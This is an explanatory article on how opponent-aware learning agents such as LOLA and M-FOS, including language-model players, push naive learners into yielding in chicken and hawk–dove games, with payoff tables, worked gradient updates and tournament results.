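# Learning-aware agents in chicken and hawk–dove: who is made to yield, and when both crash

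## What are chicken and hawk–dove, and what is a learning-aware agent?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other backs down, and both do worst when neither backs down. It is named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other along a narrow road. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Political scientists and economists use the game to model nuclear brinkmanship and other standoffs. Biologists call it hawk–dove, where two animals contest a territory or a mate and each can fight or give way.

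Textbook treatments ask what two players would do if they already understood the game. Many software agents instead start with more or less arbitrary habits, play many rounds, and gradually shift toward whatever earned more. Machine-learning researchers call an agent learning-aware, or opponent-aware, if it is designed to take account of this process in its opponent. In chicken, such an agent can keep going straight, accept some crashes, and profit once the opponent has learned to swerve. Chicken is a hard case for these agents because two of them may both go straight, each predicting that the other will swerve.

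### Payoffs and equilibria

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) reports experiments on learning agents that can predict each other's choices. It gives numerical payoffs for a version of chicken. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

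Game theorists label one player's four possible payoffs with letters. T (temptation) is the 40 for going straight when the other player swerves. R (reward) is the 30 each player gets when both swerve. S (sucker's payoff) is the 0 for swerving when the other goes straight, and P (punishment) is the −30 for a crash. Any game of this shape with T > R > S > P is a game of chicken. Because T > R, going straight is the better reply to a player who swerves, and because S > P, swerving is the better reply to a player who goes straight. Since R > S, a player who swerves prefers that the other swerve too.

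A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players who swerve are not in equilibrium, since either could raise their payoff from 30 to 40 by going straight. Two players who crash are not in equilibrium either, since each could raise their payoff from −30 to 0 by swerving. If player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, player 1 would fall from 40 to 30 by swerving, and player 2 would fall from 0 to −30 by going straight. That pair is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. These are the two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. Each player prefers the one in which they go straight, which gives them 40 rather than 0, and the payoffs give no reason to select one over the other. Hutter calls this an equilibrium selection problem.

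Chicken also has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose player 2 goes straight with probability q. Player 1 then expects 40(1 − q) − 30q from going straight and 30(1 − q) from swerving. The first exceeds the second by

10 − 40q,

which is zero when q = 1/4. At that value player 1 is indifferent between the two actions and has no reason to depart from any mixture of them, including a mixture that goes straight a quarter of the time. The same holds with the players exchanged, so both going straight with probability 1/4 is an equilibrium. In letters,

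q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)) = 10 / (10 + 30) = 1/4.

A player gains T − R by going straight instead of swerving against a swerver, and loses S − P by doing so against someone who also goes straight. A worse crash therefore makes players go straight less often. If P were −90, each would go straight one time in ten.

When q is 1/4, both players swerve in 9 rounds out of 16 on average, exactly one goes straight in 6, and they crash in 1. Each player's expected payoff is 22.5 per round. That is more than the 20 each would average by taking turns at the two pure equilibria, but less than the 30 each would get if both always swerved, which self-interested players cannot sustain in a single round.

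### The biologists' version

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wanted to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so seldom use them on their own species. They introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly a way of behaving that no rare mutant can improve on when most of the population adopts it. They simulated contests among five strategies, scoring +60 for a win and −100 for a serious injury. One strategy, Hawk, always attacked, and another, Mouse, retreated at the first dangerous blow. Hawk averaged 80 against Mouse, two Mice averaged 29 each, Mouse averaged 19.5 against Hawk, and two Hawks averaged −19.5 each. Taken by themselves, these four averages have the same ordering as the payoffs in chicken, though the paper contains no strategy called Dove and no general formula.

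The formula came three years later. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, let two animals contest something worth V, with each animal either escalating or merely displaying and retreating if the other escalates. Their symbol for the cost of injury was D; more recent work, such as Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, uses a C. Two evenly matched hawks each have a half chance of winning V and a half chance of paying C. Two doves each have a half chance of winning V unhurt. A hawk takes everything from a dove. The payoffs to the animal named at the left are:

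| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

In hawk–dove, T is V, R is V/2, S is 0 and P is (V − C)/2. Any positive V gives T > R > S, and S > P holds exactly when C > V, so hawk–dove is chicken whenever the cost of injury exceeds the value of the prize. With these payoffs, the formula for the mixed equilibrium gives V/C, the probability of escalating that Maynard Smith and Parker derive. They find that contestants always escalate when V exceeds C.

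Hutter's table gives players the same incentives as a hawk–dove contest with V = 20 and C = 80. In both games, the aggressive option earns 10 more than yielding against an opponent who yields, and 30 less against one who does not. Players who compare only their own two options would therefore behave identically in the two games. Hutter's table is still not an exact hawk–dove game, which requires R to be half of T. Two doves share the same V that a hawk would take when facing a dove, whereas two swerving players in Hutter's game earn more in total than a pair in which one yields.

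The mixed equilibrium is stable only when the animals cannot tell their roles apart. Maynard Smith and Parker consider a contest between the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer, where both know their roles and the roles affect neither the prize nor the odds of winning a fight. Escalating with probability V/C is then unstable. The stable rules are "escalate if discoverer, retreat if latecomer" and "escalate if latecomer, retreat if discoverer", and under either one the animals never fight. A label unrelated to strength or need can therefore settle who yields, and something similar happens between two learning agents.

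The prisoner's dilemma differs from chicken in a single inequality. In Hutter's version of the prisoner's dilemma, P is 10 instead of −30, so P > S and the best reply to a player who holds firm is to hold firm too. In chicken the best reply to such a player is to yield, so a reputation for never swerving is useful.

### Two learners who ignore each other's learning

A naive learner improves its own payoff step by step and treats the other player as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use the term for the ordinary approach in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. They point out that this approach is flawed because the other player is usually learning too.

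In chicken the simplest naive learner has one adjustable number, its probability of going straight. Call the two learners' probabilities x and y. After each round a learner nudges its number in whichever direction raises its expected payoff, and the nudge is larger where the payoff changes faster. This procedure is gradient ascent. The slope it needs is the difference between the two options worked out above, so the rules are

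x → x + δ(10 − 40y)

y → y + δ(10 − 40x),

where δ is a small number, the learning rate, and a probability that would leave the range from 0 to 1 stops at the edge. Each learner goes straight more often if the other goes straight less than a quarter of the time, and less often otherwise.

Suppose x starts at 0.30 and y at 0.28, with δ at 0.01. Both numbers are above a quarter, so both learners begin by backing off, and the second backs off faster because it faces the bolder opponent. After one step the numbers are 0.288 and 0.260, and after two they are 0.284 and 0.245. The second learner is now below a quarter, which makes going straight the better choice for the first, so x starts to rise while y keeps falling. By the tenth step the second learner always swerves, and by the fifteenth the first always goes straight. A head start of two percentage points was enough to give the first learner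 a payoff of 40 and the second a payoff of 0.

Subtracting one rule from the other shows why, since the gap x − y is multiplied by 1 + 40δ at every step, here 1.4, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. Adding the rules shows that the pair's combined distance from the mixed equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − 40δ, here 0.6. Two naive learners therefore approach the mixed equilibrium in x + y but move away from it in x − y, and the movement away eventually dominates. Neither symmetric outcome is stable, because the slope is −30 for both when they always crash, which makes them swerve more often, and +10 for both when they always swerve, which makes them swerve less often.

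*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) works out how gradient learners behave in every two-player, two-action game, assuming each player knows the payoffs and can see the other's current probabilities. In some games the learners circle forever, and only their average payoffs match those of an equilibrium. In chicken they settle at a Nash equilibrium on the boundary, where at least one player always picks the same action. The proof doesn't cover one case. In a symmetric game, two learners with exactly equal starting points remain equal and settle at 1/4 each. This outcome is unstable, because even the smallest difference between them starts to grow at once.

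More complex learners split in the same way. Hutter's agents each have four adjustable probabilities, including how often to act on a prediction of the opponent's move and how to respond to that prediction. When both agents learn naively, one ends up always going straight and the other always swerving. Their starting values differ only by small random amounts, but these differences determine which agent gets which role. Their average payoff is 20, compared with 30 if both swerved.

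Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, found the pattern without writing down a payoff table in advance. They trained two neural-network agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid, with a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for colliding and a small one for each moment of delay. Although the starting positions were symmetric, one agent learned to head straight for its target and the other learned to step aside or wait. The agent that happened to find the reward first took the bold role. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many training runs ended this way, so their paper doesn't show how reliably the split occurs. The game also differs slightly from Hutter's, since an agent that avoids gets the same reward whether or not the other avoids too.

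### Agents that reckon with learning

When both players are naive learners, luck decides who yields. A shaper is an agent that tries to influence the outcome by choosing its behaviour partly for the effect on what the other player learns. Foerster and colleagues' rule, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), does this by evaluating the agent's payoff after the opponent's expected next learning step. Foerster and colleagues credit earlier work with predicting that step and responding to it, and say that LOLA adds deliberate influence over the step's direction.

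The other player can influence a naive learner's probability of going straight, which falls whenever that player goes straight more than a quarter of the time. The learner responds the same way whether its opponent drifted into going straight that often or does so deliberately to make the learner swerve more often.

A shaper predicts its opponent's next step using the look-ahead rate, which is the learning rate it assumes the opponent has. Hutter calls this the opponent learning rate and stresses that it need not equal the opponent's real one. At zero, the shaper becomes a naive learner. Well above the real rate, its calculation resembles looking several of the opponent's steps ahead, but the opponent may never move that far. Hutter treats this rate as a choice for the person who deploys the agent, who might raise it in the hope of outmanoeuvring a rival's agent. In a prisoner's dilemma or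 a game of chicken, that person cares only about their own agent's payoff.

Surplus here means the sum of the two players' payoffs, which Foerster and colleagues give as one measure of social welfare. A shaper can raise its own payoff while lowering the surplus. In Hutter's version of chicken, an agent whose opponent has learned to yield gets the whole surplus of 40, whereas two players who both swerve would split 60.

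## How does a learning-aware agent make a learner yield?

A shaper makes a learner yield by going straight often enough that swerving becomes the learner's better option, and by keeping this up until the learner has adjusted. Let p be the shaper's probability of going straight and q the learner's. In Hutter's version of chicken the expected payoffs are

V₁ = 30 + 10p − 30q − 40pq for the shaper, and

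V₂ = 30 + 10q − 30p − 40pq for the learner.

The slope of V₂ in q is 10 − 40p, as before, so a naive learner backs off whenever p is above 1/4, whatever its own q. The slope is −10 at p = 1/2 and −30 at p = 1, so a larger p makes the learner back off faster.

The simplest way to make a learner yield is to go straight every time. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) introduced a player called Bully that does this. Bully works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff against that reply. With Hutter's payoffs, Bully gets 40 by going straight, because the opponent's best reply is to swerve, and 0 by swerving, because the opponent's best reply is to go straight. Game theorists call a player who moves first in this way a Stackelberg leader.

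The opponents in Littman and Stone's experiments were Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually pick the action with the higher estimate. Against Bully, a Q-learner's estimate for going straight falls until it is lower than its estimate for swerving, so the method doesn't depend on the learner following a gradient. These Q-learners chose at random in a tenth of rounds, so even one that had learned to yield still went straight, and crashed, in about one round in twenty.

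Bully needs both players' payoffs and never reacts to what the learner does. LOLA recalculates its behaviour after every step, but in chicken it usually ends up behaving as Bully does.

### The LOLA update and its three terms

A LOLA agent asks how V₁ changes with p once the learner has taken its next step. Foerster and colleagues write the predicted step as the learner's own slope times the look-ahead rate η:

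Δq = η(10 − 40p).

They then approximate the shaper's payoff after that step with a straight line:

V₁(p, q + Δq) ≈ V₁(p, q) + Δq × (slope of V₁ in q).

The slope of V₁ in q is −(30 + 40p), so the shaper loses 30 + 40p per unit increase in q, as the learner goes straight more often. The shaper differentiates the right-hand side with respect to p to find which way to move p. The second part of that side is a product of two factors that both depend on p, so its derivative has two terms, and the whole update has three.

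| Term | General form | In Hutter's chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Own gain | slope of V₁ in p | 10 − 40q |
| Anticipation | Δq × (change in the slope of V₁ in q as p rises) | −40η(10 − 40p) |
| Shaping | (slope of V₁ in q) × (change in Δq as p rises) | 40η(30 + 40p) |

A naive learner uses only own gain. Anticipation adjusts for how the learner's behaviour will have changed by the time the shaper's new behaviour takes effect. Going straight is worth more than it looks now if the learner is about to back off, and less if the learner is about to get bolder. Shaping is the value to the shaper of changing the learner's next step.

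In chicken the shaping term is positive for every p and q, so it always moves the shaper towards going straight. It is the product of two negative numbers, the effect of p on the learner's slope and the effect of q on the shaper's payoff. Raising p lowers the learner's slope by 40 per unit here, and by (T − R) + (S − P) in general. Raising q lowers the shaper's payoff because a player does better when the other swerves, whatever that player does (R > S and T > P). Anticipation is negative when p is below 1/4, but in Hutter's game shaping always outweighs it, and the two add up to η(800 + 3200p).

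In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in chicken, a player with a single fixed probability of defecting cannot influence the learner's direction. With Hutter's payoffs for that game, the learner's slope is always 10, because defecting gives it 10 more than cooperating against either action, so the shaping term is zero. Foerster and colleagues got LOLA agents to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent's choice can depend on what the other did in the previous round. In chicken, a shaper doesn't need such conditional behaviour, because going straight more often is enough to move the learner.

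Published versions of the rule differ in which terms they keep. Foerster and colleagues dropped anticipation, arguing that LOLA is about shaping the opponent's step, and left the effect of restoring it to future work. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restored it and also studied LookAhead, a rule that keeps own gain and anticipation but drops shaping. Hutter keeps all three terms and computes the payoff after the learner's step in full instead of approximating it with a straight line. Here "first-order LOLA" means the version with the straight-line approximation and "exact LOLA" means Hutter's, though Foerster and colleagues use both phrases in other senses.

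### One update, worked through

Hutter's agents adjust their probabilities through log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, +2.5 means about 92%, and −2.5 means about 8%. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the own-gain term is multiplied by p(1 − p). The anticipation and shaping terms are also multiplied by p(1 − p), and by q(1 − q) twice, once for the size of the learner's step and once for the step's effect on q.

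Suppose both players start at 50%, and both the learning rates and the look-ahead rate are 1. Then p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are both 1/4, and the shaper's first-order update is

own gain: 1/4 × (10 − 20) = −2.5

anticipation: 1/4 × 1/16 × 400 = +6.25

shaping: 1/4 × 1/16 × 2000 = +31.25

total: +35.

If the shaper followed only its own gain, it would back off, because its opponent goes straight half the time. The other two terms in its update reverse the sign and push it toward going straight. The learner does follow only its own gain, so its log-odds of going straight fall by 2.5, and it now goes straight 7.6% of the time. Two more updates give the following:

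| | Shaper goes straight | Learner goes straight | Shaper's expected payoff | Learner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 update | almost 100% | 7.6% | 34.7 | −2.3 |
| After 2 updates | almost 100% | 1.0% | 39.3 | −0.3 |
| After 3 updates | almost 100% | 0.7% | 39.5 | −0.2 |

The learner's steps shrink as q(1 − q) shrinks, so its progress slows. Nearly all of its few remaining attempts to go straight end in a crash.

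The shaper's updates affect the learner only from the second step on. Letcher and colleagues point out that LOLA's calculation treats the opponent as reacting to the shaper's new parameters at once, when a real opponent cannot see them until the next step. The learner's first step was −2.5 because p had been 1/2, and it would have been the same against another naive learner. If the shaper had also backed off to 7.6%, the learner would then have had an incentive to go straight again and climbed to about 12%. Instead, the shaper was almost certain to go straight, and the learner fell to 1%.

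The other versions of LOLA move the shaper in the same direction, but by different amounts. Without anticipation, as in Foerster and colleagues' rule, the shaper moves by +28.75. Exact LOLA moves it by only +10.5, because it accounts for the learner having less room to back off as it approaches 0%, which the straight-line approximation ignores. Any of these steps takes the shaper above 99.99%. Even LookAhead moves it by +3.75, to about 98%, because expecting the learner to back off is already a reason to go straight.

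Shaping matters most when the other two terms, own gain and anticipation, push the shaper toward yielding. Suppose the shaper starts at 10% and the learner at 40%. If both were naive learners, the bolder one would win. Own gain is −0.54, and anticipation is −1.24 because the learner is about to become even bolder. Shaping is +7.05, so the first-order shaper jumps from 10% to 96%. The learner is still responding to the shaper's old 10%, so it climbs to 74%. For one round they crash with a probability of about 70%, and the shaper's expected payoff is −11. The learner then drops to 1.2%, and the shaper gets the better equilibrium despite having started much less bold.

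Sometimes the shaper yields instead. The shaping term is always positive, but with log-odds it is very small when q is close to 0 or 1, because a learner that nearly always takes the same action barely changes its policy. If the shaper starts at 50% and the learner at 95%, the first-order update is −5.6 and the shaper swerves. The update changes sign at a q of about 88%.

The look-ahead rate η matters in a similar way. When both agents start with a 50% chance of going straight, the shaper's first-order update is −2.5 + 37.5η, which is positive only if η exceeds 1/15. Below that, the shaper backs off too, though slightly less than the learner. That small difference can be enough to make the learner yield, as it was between two naive learners. With η at 0.01, the shaper falls to 11% and the learner to 8%, but within a few more updates the shaper is going straight most of the time while the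 learner backs off.

All of this requires the shaper to know q and how the learner's payoff depends on both players' behaviour. Foerster and colleagues relax these requirements in two stages. First, the agents estimate the slopes from large batches of sampled play instead of computing them from a formula. Then the shaper also estimates the learner's policy by finding the parameters that make the learner's recent actions most likely. In a game with one probability per player, that estimate is the share of recent rounds in which the learner went straight. The shaper still needs the learner's rewards and still assumes that the learner follows its gradient.

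### M-FOS: the same end without derivatives

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) drops those assumptions. Its method, M-FOS, treats the whole course of the opponent's learning as a game, called the meta-game. Each move in the meta-game is the choice of a policy for an entire episode of the underlying game. The reward is what that policy earns during the episode, and the state is the pair of policies that the two players currently have.

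In each training run, both players start with random policies and play an episode. The opponent then updates itself by whatever rule it uses, while the shaper's meta-policy, a small neural network, takes in both players' last policies and produces the shaper's next one. They play again, and a run lasts 100 episodes in chicken and the other small games. The training procedure changes the meta-policy only after a run ends, to raise the shaper's total reward over the run. Each new run begins with fresh random policies, so the shaper meets the same kind of learner from scratch many times. To improve the meta-policy, Lu and colleagues used either PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of randomly altered networks and builds the next generation from the best. Neither method differentiates through the opponent's learning.

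Hutter's payoffs show why this leads to going straight. We can compare two crude policies for the shaper against the same learner, starting at 50%, and treat each episode as a single round.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper always goes straight | 5 | 39.96 | about 40 |
| Shaper always swerves | 15 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Swerving scores 10 more than going straight in the first episode, but going straight scores far more over two episodes. This is because one encounter with a shaper that always goes straight cuts the learner's probability of going straight from 50% to well under 1%, while one encounter with a shaper that swerves raises it to 92%. A method that tries policies and compares their totals over 100 episodes can discover that going straight is better without knowing why the learner changed.

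The longer horizon also changes how the shaper should treat a stubborn learner. First-order LOLA swerved when it met a learner with a 95% chance of going straight. A player who always goes straight against that learner expects −26.5 in the first episode, −17.4 in the second, and at least 36 in each later episode. LOLA looks one step ahead, so it misses most of the later gain. A meta-policy trained on the total payoff across episodes has a reason to accept the first two losses, though training may not find that policy.

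Although M-FOS is model-free, it still gets information about its opponent. In the small games, the meta-policy sees the opponent's exact policy after every episode. In a larger grid game, Lu and colleagues gave it only the record of recent play. Because M-FOS isn't given the opponent's learning rule, it has to learn through practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article for general readers, lists the many training episodes this requires as an open problem, particularly where mistakes during training could be dangerous, as with self-driving cars. LOLA doesn't need this practice because it calculates the learner's reaction from a formula. M-FOS needs similar learners to practise on, and a shaper that meets its opponent only once may not have any.

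*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models. The naive agent updates its parameters after every episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of a trial, after it has seen the opponent change several times. This lets the shaper's training account for how its behaviour affects the opponent's learning.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

Writers on chicken have long described a similar tactic, in which a driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window and can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A New Statesman article cites this and feigning drunkenness as cases where it could be rational to appear irrational. Littman and Stone write that in chicken "there is an incentive to act stupid". Hutter compares throwing away the wheel with a learning agent that moves towards going straight unconditionally. His agents can act on a prediction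 of the opponent's move, so for them the tactic means going straight and no longer acting on that prediction.

The driver without a wheel and the shaper both rely on the other player's best reply, which is to swerve. The learner yields because it was built to raise its own payoff against its current opponent, and the shaper changes neither its payoffs nor its learning rule. Neither tactic would influence a player that ignored its own payoff.

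Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it before the cars meet and understands what it implies. Shaping needs no such signal, only a learner that keeps adjusting to its payoffs. The learner may not know that its opponent is trying to influence it, or even represent the opponent as an agent. However, the shaper must keep going straight while the learner is still learning to yield, and that period usually includes some crashes.

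The driver also gives up the ability to swerve, whereas nothing formally binds the shaper. Being bound would matter only until the learner's q falls below 1/4, because until then the shaper's own gain favours swerving and the look-ahead terms have to outweigh it. After that, going straight is the shaper's own best reply. In the worked update from 50%, q fell below 1/4 in a single step.

A shaper can nevertheless lose the ability to turn back because its later updates become too small. After the first-order update of +35, the factor p(1 − p) that scales all its later steps is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the opponent is not a learner and goes straight every time, the shaper's slope points towards swerving, but its steps are so small that it would never get there in practice. Under exact LOLA, where the first update is only +10.5, the shaper would start to swerve after roughly 1,200 further updates,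 having crashed in almost every round until then.

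## What happened when such agents were trained against ordinary learners?

A shaper trained against naive learners almost always gets the equilibrium that favours it when it plays a naive learner. M-FOS did so in two tournaments with very different payoffs, and language models trained on a similar scheme did so in 29 of 30 training runs. LOLA's results are more mixed. These results need to be compared with games between two naive learners, because one of them often ends up yielding even without a shaper.

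### Two ordinary learners

The collision-avoidance experiment by Reddi and Vinnicombe had no shaper. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a Q-learner that makes its estimates with a neural network. It received the grid as an image, with separate layers for its own position, the other agent's position and the edge it had to reach. One agent still learned to go straight and the other to yield, stepping aside when they had to pass head-on and waiting when their paths crossed at right angles. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected a symmetric solution in which the agents shared the burden of avoiding each other.

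The agent that found the reward first took the bold role, and the other then had to learn to cross the grid while the first kept moving straight through it. Nobody designed the first agent to influence the second, but the second adapted to it much as a learner adapts to a shaper. Yielding also caused only a short delay.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports a baseline in which two copies of a small language model, both trained as naive learners, played chicken. Each player got 2 if both swerved and −5 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got 1 and the other got 3. Over ten training runs, each player averaged 2.00. Every run ended in one of the two pure equilibria, so each player must have gone straight in five of them. Both players would also have averaged 2 by always swerving, but no run ended that way.

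The experiments below use different payoffs, so this section compares them by the shaper's lead, which is the share of rounds in which the shaper alone went straight minus the share in which the learner alone did. The lead is 1 if the learner always yields, 0 if neither player has the advantage, and −1 if the shaper always yields. It equals the shaper's average score minus the learner's, divided by T − S, because in a symmetric game the players earn the same when they choose the same action and their payoffs differ by T − S when only one goes straight.

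### The M-FOS tournament

Lu and colleagues set T at 1, R at 0, S at −1 and P at −100, so a crash was a hundred times worse than yielding. They paired M-FOS, LOLA and a naive learner with one another and with M-MAML, an agent they designed. M-MAML trains over many simulated encounters only to choose its starting policy, and then learns naively. The other agents started from random policies. Each pair went through 100 updates, and they computed the expected payoffs exactly instead of sampling rounds. They ran each experiment ten times.

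Against the naive learner, the results were:

| Agent | Its score | Learner's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 0.97 | −1.03 | 1.00 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | −0.97 | 0.96 |
| M-MAML | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Another naive learner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

M-FOS scored 0.97 out of a possible 1, whether Lu and colleagues trained it with PPO or with the genetic algorithm. It lost the remaining 0.03 to crashes. A crash lowers the two players' combined score by 200, and that score was −0.06, so about 3 rounds in 10,000 were crashes. LOLA crashed about half as often. Most of LOLA's shortfall came from cases where it did not go straight or the learner did not yield.

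These payoffs make a naive learner yield very easily. The mixed-equilibrium formula implies that it backs off whenever its opponent goes straight more than 1% of the time, compared with 25% in Hutter's game. Suppose each policy is a single probability, both players start at 50%, and the learning rate is 1, as Lu and colleagues set it. The learner's slope is 1 − 100 × 0.5 = −49, and a quarter of that is added to its log-odds of going straight, which drop from 0 to −12.25. After one update it goes straight about once in 200,000 rounds, and its steps are then too small to bring it back within 100 updates.

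As in the earlier worked example, the learner would take the same first step against another naive learner. A shaper therefore doesn't have to make the learner swerve, and only has to go straight from then on. The near-perfect scores of M-FOS and LOLA mostly measure whether an agent takes advantage of a learner that has already yielded. This may also be why M-MAML did so poorly. After its chosen start, it follows its own gradient, and the risk of losing 100 pushes it towards swerving too.

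The scores also seem to leave out the opening episode. Two random policies crash about a quarter of the time, so each player loses about 25 on average in that episode, or 0.25 per episode over a run of 100. If the scores included that episode, two naive learners would have averaged about −0.25, but they scored 0.

M-MAML's chosen starting point gave it some protection. Against M-MAML, LOLA's lead fell to 0.41, with LOLA scoring 0.40 and M-MAML −0.42. M-FOS still had a lead of 0.97, scoring 0.86 to M-MAML's −1.08.

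### A milder crash

A learner is harder to force to yield when crashing is not much worse than yielding. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a chicken tournament in which each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes straight half the time, so a learner in a single-round version of this game backs off only if its opponent goes straight more often than that. A random opponent is about as likely to push the learner toward going straight as toward swerving.

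The players met in matches of 20 rounds and could adapt after each match, for 50 matches. The naive learner had five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After each match it took one exact gradient step. Lee and colleagues entered six other methods:

- M-FOS, which again sees the opponent's exact policy.
- SHAPER, a single recurrent network that plays the game and carries a memory of earlier matches. It sees only the record of play.
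- LOLA-OM, a version of LOLA that estimates the opponent's policy from its moves.
- POLA-OM*, a later refinement of LOLA that also estimates the opponent's policy.
- DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method. A neural network acts as the agent's learning rule, and training adjusts that network to raise the agent's total reward over a whole series of matches.
- Reciprocator, which adds to its own reward a term tied to the opponent's returns.

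The scores against the naive learner were:

| Method | Its score | Learner's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 3.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| POLA-OM* | 3.87 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| DUOS | 3.51 | 1.74 | 0.59 |
| LOLA-OM | 3.18 | 2.34 | 0.28 |
| Reciprocator | 2.69 | 2.08 | 0.20 |

For M-FOS, this is better evidence than the original tournament, because the payoffs here don't make the learner swerve almost automatically. The scores also include some of the points lost in crashes while making the learner yield. A pair earns 5 in total when exactly one player goes straight, but M-FOS and the learner earned 4.89, so at least 2% of their rounds, or about 20 in 1,000, were crashes.

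Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues also checked their copy of M-FOS against the original result. They decided in advance that it would pass if M-FOS outscored the learner. It did so in all five training runs, with M-FOS averaging 3.94 and the learner 0.99. M-FOS had first been trained for 1,024 updates, each based on 4,096 simulated series of 100 matches, or about four million series in all. It trained against the same kind of learner that it later met in the tournament.

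LOLA led by only 0.28, compared with 0.96 in the original tournament. The two players' scores add up to 5.52, between the 5 that a pair earns when one yields and the 6 it earns when both swerve, so both must have swerved in at least half of the rounds. Their moves could depend on the previous round, so they may have learned to answer swerving with swerving, much as LOLA agents learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Another possible reason for the smaller lead is that LOLA-OM had to estimate the learner's policy from 20 rounds per match, while Lu and colleagues' version had the exact policy. Lee and colleagues did not test these two explanations separately. Either way, LOLA's tendency to go straight is strong when a policy is one number but weaker in a repeated game with a mild crash.

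Unusually, Lee and colleagues trained DUOS's rule only on the prisoner's dilemma and then used it in chicken unchanged. It still got the learner to yield in at least 59% of rounds without access to the learner's policy or payoffs, but it was less reliable than the methods trained on chicken.

### Language models as players

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested whether the same thing happens when both players are language models. The model was gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt listed the payoffs and, after the first round, the outcome of the previous round. The model had to answer with a single letter, S to swerve or G to go straight. A player lost 6 points for any other output, one more than for a crash. Such outputs made up about 1% of actions in chicken, and the experimenters left those rounds out of the results.

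Both players learned through PPO, which adjusted only a small set of weights added to the model. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the shaper updated only after a trial of five games. Its prompt also included a running count of each of the four outcomes since the trial began. The reported scores come from 100 more games that each pair played after training.

In five training runs the shaper averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. The best possible scores were 3 for the shaper and 1 for an opponent that always yields. Early in training the shaper began to swerve much less often, and the opponent then settled on swerving. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the shaper cooperated some of the time for a long stretch to keep its opponent cooperating, and only gradually moved to near-total exploitation. The scores held up in longer games of 50 and 100 rounds.

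The experimenters then varied the opponent's starting policy. A language model's first choices depend heavily on the letters that stand for the actions, so they measured the model's preferences for all 325 pairs of capital letters. They picked pairs that made the opponent swerve about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time at the start, averaged over the prompts it could receive. Its choices also varied widely with the previous round. The boldest opponent swerved 47% of the time after a round in which both players had swerved, but only 2% of the time after a round in which it had gone straight and the other player had swerved.

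| Opponent swerves at first | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| About 50% | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| About 25% | 2.95 | 1.05 |

Even an opponent that started by going straight three-quarters of the time ended up swerving almost always.

Two further tests changed the wording of the prompt. Putting the payoffs in a table made little difference, with scores of 2.99 and 1.01. Listing the actions in reverse order made both models swerve about 99% of the time at the start. In some runs their policies then did not change, because the payoff when both swerved was acceptable and neither player ever tried going straight. The experimenters added a bonus for varied choices and gradually reduced it during training. With this bonus, the shaper got the better equilibrium in four of the five runs, while both players kept swerving in the fifth. That was the only one of the 30 chicken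 runs in which the shaper did not get the better equilibrium.

### Was it shaping?

If chance alone decided the roles, the shaper would win all five runs of the main experiment about 3% of the time, and would almost never win 29 of 30. So something about the shaper gave it the advantage, but it differed from its opponent in several ways.

One difference between the shaper and a naive learner was the extra information in the shaper's prompt. To test whether this mattered, the experimenters trained two naive learners and gave one of them a count of the outcomes so far in the current game. That player averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38 and won the bold role in four runs out of five. The information may not have caused this, because the player also started in a favourable position, going straight while its opponent swerved in 40% of rounds at the beginning of training. When the experimenters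 changed the opponent's letters so that 46% of the first rounds went the other way, the player with the extra information lost all five runs, scoring 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00. A shaper facing an opponent with those same letters scored 2.99.

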